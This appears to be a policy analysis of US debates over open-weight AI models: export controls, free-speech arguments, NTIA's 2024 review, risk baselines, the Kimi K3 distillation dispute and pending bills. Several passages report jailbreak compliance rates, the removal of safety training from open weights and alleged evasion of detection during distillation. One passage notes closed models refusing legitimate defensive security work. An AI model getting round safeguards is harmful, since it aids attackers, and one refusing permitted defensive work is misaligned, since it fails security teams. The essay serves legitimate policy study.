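This dispute is most likely to return in export law, because it already gives the Commerce Department licensing powers. In the 1990s, the export rules exempted most publicly available software, but not encryption. The Biden administration treated published weights more leniently. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that this control did not cover open-weight models. NetChoice's complaint about the rule's controls on weights therefore concerned closed models.

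The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. A June 2026 essay from the Harvard Law Review treats the control on weights as gone, while Hedger wrote in October 2025 that the rule had yet to be formally rescinded. Either way, the rule did not require a licence to publish open weights. In August 2025 the White House science chief, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

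In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted closed models in another way, with a directive that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

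The directive did not restrict published weights. But Mayer Brown warns that the precedent could affect far more than one or two developers if the department now treats AI models themselves as controlled technology. If officials used similar powers to stop a developer from posting weights online, the dispute would look much more like *Bernstein*, though an important difference is that Bernstein was publishing source code rather than weights.

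### Rulings on AI outputs

Recent court arguments about AI and speech have mostly concerned what chatbots write. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. As a trial court ruling, it doesn't bind other courts, and it did not concern the publication of weights.

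Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) disputes the judge's reasoning. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design safeguards. For the second point he relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case about social media. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) argues that outputs belong in categories that receive less protection, such as tools that help people speak or listen.

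Neither view settles the status of weights. Rozenshtein compares them to the object code of a video game. He thinks the code is not speech, but the government still could not ban the game, because people have a right to play it. Similarly, a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all. But most people use models through a company's service and do not need the weights, so Rozenshtein thinks this argument will seldom protect publishing them.

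### Writing without a company's rules

Some users have reasons to run or adapt a model themselves. CDT told NTIA that models such as Mistral 7B were small enough to run privately on a laptop or even a phone. It also pointed to researchers who had adapted Llama 2 to Southeast Asian languages and local cultural norms. The Abundance Institute said it was building tools on Mixtral 8x7B, partly because its positions on AI policy might conflict with those of the companies that sell models.

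These are real benefits for free expression, but they do not give anyone a constitutional right to be free of a company's rules. The First Amendment limits the government, and a private company can generally refuse to write something or close a customer's account. The benefits also shrink when a hosting company runs the model, since that company's content rules may apply.

A narrow ban on dangerous models would leave most of this freedom intact, since people could still run smaller models at home. But those models would be weaker than the ones customers of closed services could use, so a journalist with confidential documents might have to choose between keeping them private and getting the best analysis of them. Running a model at home would also hide requests for help with a weapon.

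## The dispute over risk, from the 2024 inquiry to the 2026 ban debate

In 2024, the trade groups wanted NTIA to determine, before the government restricted anything, how much harm a ban on publishing weights would prevent. A court reviewing such a ban would ask the same question. The safety organisations that filed comments mostly accepted that open-weight models were useful, but they disagreed with the trade groups about what to do while the evidence was limited.

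### The trade groups' test

Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, urged NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. A phishing email written with an open model does harm, but the model's release added no marginal risk if a closed model or a web search would have helped the writer just as much.

BSA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce used this idea to argue that the government should have to show evidence of added harm before limiting release. The Chamber also argued that risk depends on context, so the same model may be acceptable in one use and not in another. That is true, but it complicates the case for open weights, because developers can't know how people will use the weights they publish.

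CCIA asked for a clear line between dual-use models and others, which would let developers know whether a rule will apply before they spend money on training. Nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, but a limit on computing power would give developers that certainty in advance. The Chamber objected to such limits because they don't measure risk, so the two requests are hard to satisfy together. One compromise is to use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which to restrict.

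Some companies went further than the associations. According to the Open Source Initiative, the data and AI company Databricks told NTIA that developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level", meaning the weights of the most advanced models.

### What the safety commenters proposed

None of the three main safety filings called for a general ban on open-weight models. The Center for AI Policy proposed keeping the weights of high-risk models from spreading and asked for better ways to predict when highly capable AI might arrive. It said it had also examined the benefits of open weights, but both of its recommendations are about risk.

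In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for CNAS, Withers (2024) suggested that while the United States kept its lead over China, it could encourage the spread of models about as good as China's, or slightly better, and discourage the spread of its own most advanced models. He also conceded the main benefits of open weights, including closer research, customisation and less dependence on one provider.

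The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wanted the government to sort models into risk categories, such as "high-risk" and "unacceptable-risk", with safety measures based on test results. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, it also shared one of the trade groups' main worries, that overly strict rules could concentrate the market and leave fewer people able to study the risks.

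The main argument for acting early is that nobody can recall published weights. Withers wrote that safety training, which users can undo, largely fails to remove a model's underlying abilities. People may also discover new abilities long after release. A test on release day therefore measures only the abilities testers have managed to draw out by then.

Misuse of open-weight models is also hard to detect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which studies risks from advanced AI, told NTIA that once weights are widely available, how the developer chooses to offer access has little effect on risk. MIRI conceded that closed models are vulnerable too, since users can trick them into answering forbidden questions and a provider can't be sure of catching every attempt. But a provider that finds such a trick can block it for all its customers, while a developer of open weights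 can only fix the next version.

Evidence of risk was lacking partly because the research had not been done. In a comment quoted in NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that none of the small studies so far had measured how much a model trained on virology papers would help someone develop a biological weapon. The lack of proof of risk in 2024 was therefore only weak evidence that the models were safe.

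### How small increases add up

A test of marginal risk also needs a starting point, and the choice can change the result. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some serious attack, and 10 succeed without AI. The government blocks a new open model only if it would add more than five successes a year over what existing models already allow. Developers release ten models in turn, and each adds four more successes a year. Every model passes the test, but after the tenth release 50 people a year succeed, five times as many as at the start.

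If officials had instead compared each model with the world before the first release, they would have stopped at the second model, which would have brought the total increase to eight.

The fixed baseline shows the danger that the whole series adds. But if people already have the first nine models on their computers, blocking the tenth prevents only four successes a year, as the moving baseline correctly shows. If a foreign developer is about to release an equally capable model, blocking the tenth prevents almost none. A government could sensibly use the fixed baseline to decide when the total danger has become too high, and the moving one to judge whether blocking a particular model would help.

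NTIA used a moving baseline to assess restrictions on release, counting only the risks that future open models would add to those of models already released. But it warned that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe one.

OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2025 before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. This is good evidence about a single release, and better than a test that leaves the safeguards in place, but it can't rule out a gradual rise in risk over many releases.

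### NTIA's verdict

In July 2024, NTIA decided against any restriction for the time being. It found that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could already get from the internet. The agency considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, though it thought phishing and similar deception might be the most significant near-term problem. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions then or to rule them out permanently.

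The agency had considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or actively promoting openness. It chose monitoring, with a programme in three steps that it set out in NTIA's *Recommendations*:

1. Collect evidence, through research and audits (compulsory ones if appropriate), and keep a list of possible risks. Each risk would have warning signs, thresholds and possible responses.
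2. Evaluate the evidence, including how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway", because a restriction works best before an ability appears in an open model.
3. Act where the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. Officials could require a licence before release, allow access only through a hosted service, or reduce the danger elsewhere, for instance by controlling physical materials.

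BSA and the Chamber got most of what they asked for. There was no restriction, and any future one would need significant evidence. NTIA partly agreed with the Chamber on computing power, treating it as a rough first filter. But it also undermined the Chamber's request to keep the executive order's definition by pointing out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to meet that definition, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

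NTIA listed ten factors for officials to weigh, including training data and the number of people using a model, rather than drawing the clear line CCIA wanted.

NTIA's plan matched the safety commenters' proposals more closely on monitoring than on limits. It included the forecasting that the Center for AI Policy wanted, and its thresholds with matching responses resembled The Future Society's proposal. A ban on releasing high-risk weights remained only an option. BSA's *NTIA Report Recognizes Role of Open Source AI* welcomed the outcome.

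NTIA acknowledged that, under its plan, evidence of danger might appear only after a developer had released the model. It hoped to avoid this by testing the best closed models, since open ones would probably have the same abilities within months or years. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

### What happened to the programme

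The government carried out some of the testing, but apparently not the whole programme. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. NTIA had expected the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to test leading models. In June 2025, the department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The renamed centre did evaluate open models, and in September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The difference matters to a business choosing a chatbot, but it is less useful for judging marginal risk, because a determined attacker can remove an open model's safeguards anyway. Assessing that risk requires testing what the model can do without them. The thresholds NTIA had wanted,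 each with a planned response, do not seem to have been set.

By late 2026, the gap between open and closed models had shrunk to a few months, according to Hugging Face's estimate. Withers had expected rising costs and secrecy to widen it. A government that waited for a dangerous ability to appear in a closed model would have about that long to confirm the ability, agree on a rule and start enforcing it before open models caught up.

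### Kimi K3 and the proposed ban

By summer 2026, Washington was mainly arguing about Chinese models. In June, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off on the listing to avoid friction with Beijing.

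In mid-July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was cheaper than the leading American ones and nearly as good. According to an Axios report relayed by Zhang (2026) in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, parts of the administration had already attempted de facto bans on foreign open models, and K3 revived their efforts. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), also based on Axios, describes officials considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings, which would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it.

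On 22 July, Kratsios, the White House science chief, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, that is, training its own model on Claude's outputs. He alleged that the company had used a "sophisticated internal platform" and switched access methods to avoid detection, Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. He also said it had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for the distillation claim, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

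If Kratsios was right, the safety commenters' proposals have a gap, because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through its API and publish the result even when the weights are private.

A ban on Chinese models would also do little about the dangers NTIA had studied, because someone planning an attack could still get the weights from a copy abroad. It could, however, keep American companies from depending on Chinese technology or running a model with hidden flaws. The Entity List is an especially awkward tool for this because it mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a listed company, not what they may download from it. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights after publication, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

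No general ban had followed by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. A narrower response was forming, made up of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing conversation histories in ways that helped them extract the model's reasoning.

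### The open letter of July 2026

Two days after Kratsios's accusation, 25 companies and groups published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urged policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the signatories that day. By 3 August, Nvidia and more than 270 others had signed, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

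None of the seven trade associations is on the list, although Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are. The associations' absence doesn't mean they disagreed. BSA defended open models separately that year.

The signatories conceded much of the safety commenters' case. They wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of them after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that prohibition was the wrong response because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. They also argued that closed models can fail too, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that open weights let many more people look for flaws and develop safeguards.

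This last argument draws on the history of open-source software, where publishing the code helps people find and fix mistakes. Withers had already explained in 2024 that the comparison only partly works, because a flaw in ordinary software mostly endangers its users, who have every reason to install the fix. But with a powerful model, the danger may come from the user, who has no reason to switch to a safer version.

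The argument about defenders is stronger. NTIA had also written that security teams need lawful access to models with offensive abilities to imitate real attackers. A hospital or power company may be unable to send details of its network to an outside provider, and a closed model may refuse the work. However, NTIA noted that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, and some defenders could get what they need through vetted access to closed models. The letter contains no figures on how many attacks open models have helped to cause or prevent, so it can't show which effect is larger.

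The signatories asked policymakers to distinguish distillation, a common training technique, from unlawful copying, and to address the copying through targeted legal and commercial measures.

### Federal testing and the pending bills

In early August, the White House exempted American open-weight models from its new testing framework (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework asks developers to submit closed American models for testing before release if the models have state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The tests are voluntary, but industry executives thought it risky to skip them.

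CCIA had asked the government in 2024 not to favour either kind of model, and this framework favours open ones. The exemption makes little difference for weaker open models, which wouldn't meet the standard for hacking ability. It matters only when an American open model reaches that standard, which is when testing before an irreversible release would be most useful. Officials can still learn from tests of closed models what open ones may soon do, as NTIA had suggested, but the framework gives them no way to act on that information.

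Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including open models in the review and banning any that fail. The article acknowledges the common objection that published weights spread worldwide within minutes and a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. The objection is strong against a ban on K3, which people have already downloaded. It is weaker against a rule for American developers who have not yet released their weights, unless a foreign model of equal ability is already available.

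Congress could replace the voluntary system. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer on 4 December 2026, compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate models and could block dangerous ones. For open-weight models, the power to block would be useful mainly before release.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what the safety commenters wanted, because it would require approval before releasing an advanced model. If it covers open weights, it would raise the constitutional problem of prior restraint. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend more on how the regulator used its power to block models.

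The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability covered copies altered by others, it would give companies a reason to withhold weights, as critics said California's SB 1047 would. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the pace Hugging Face estimated, open models could match today's best closed ones long before then.
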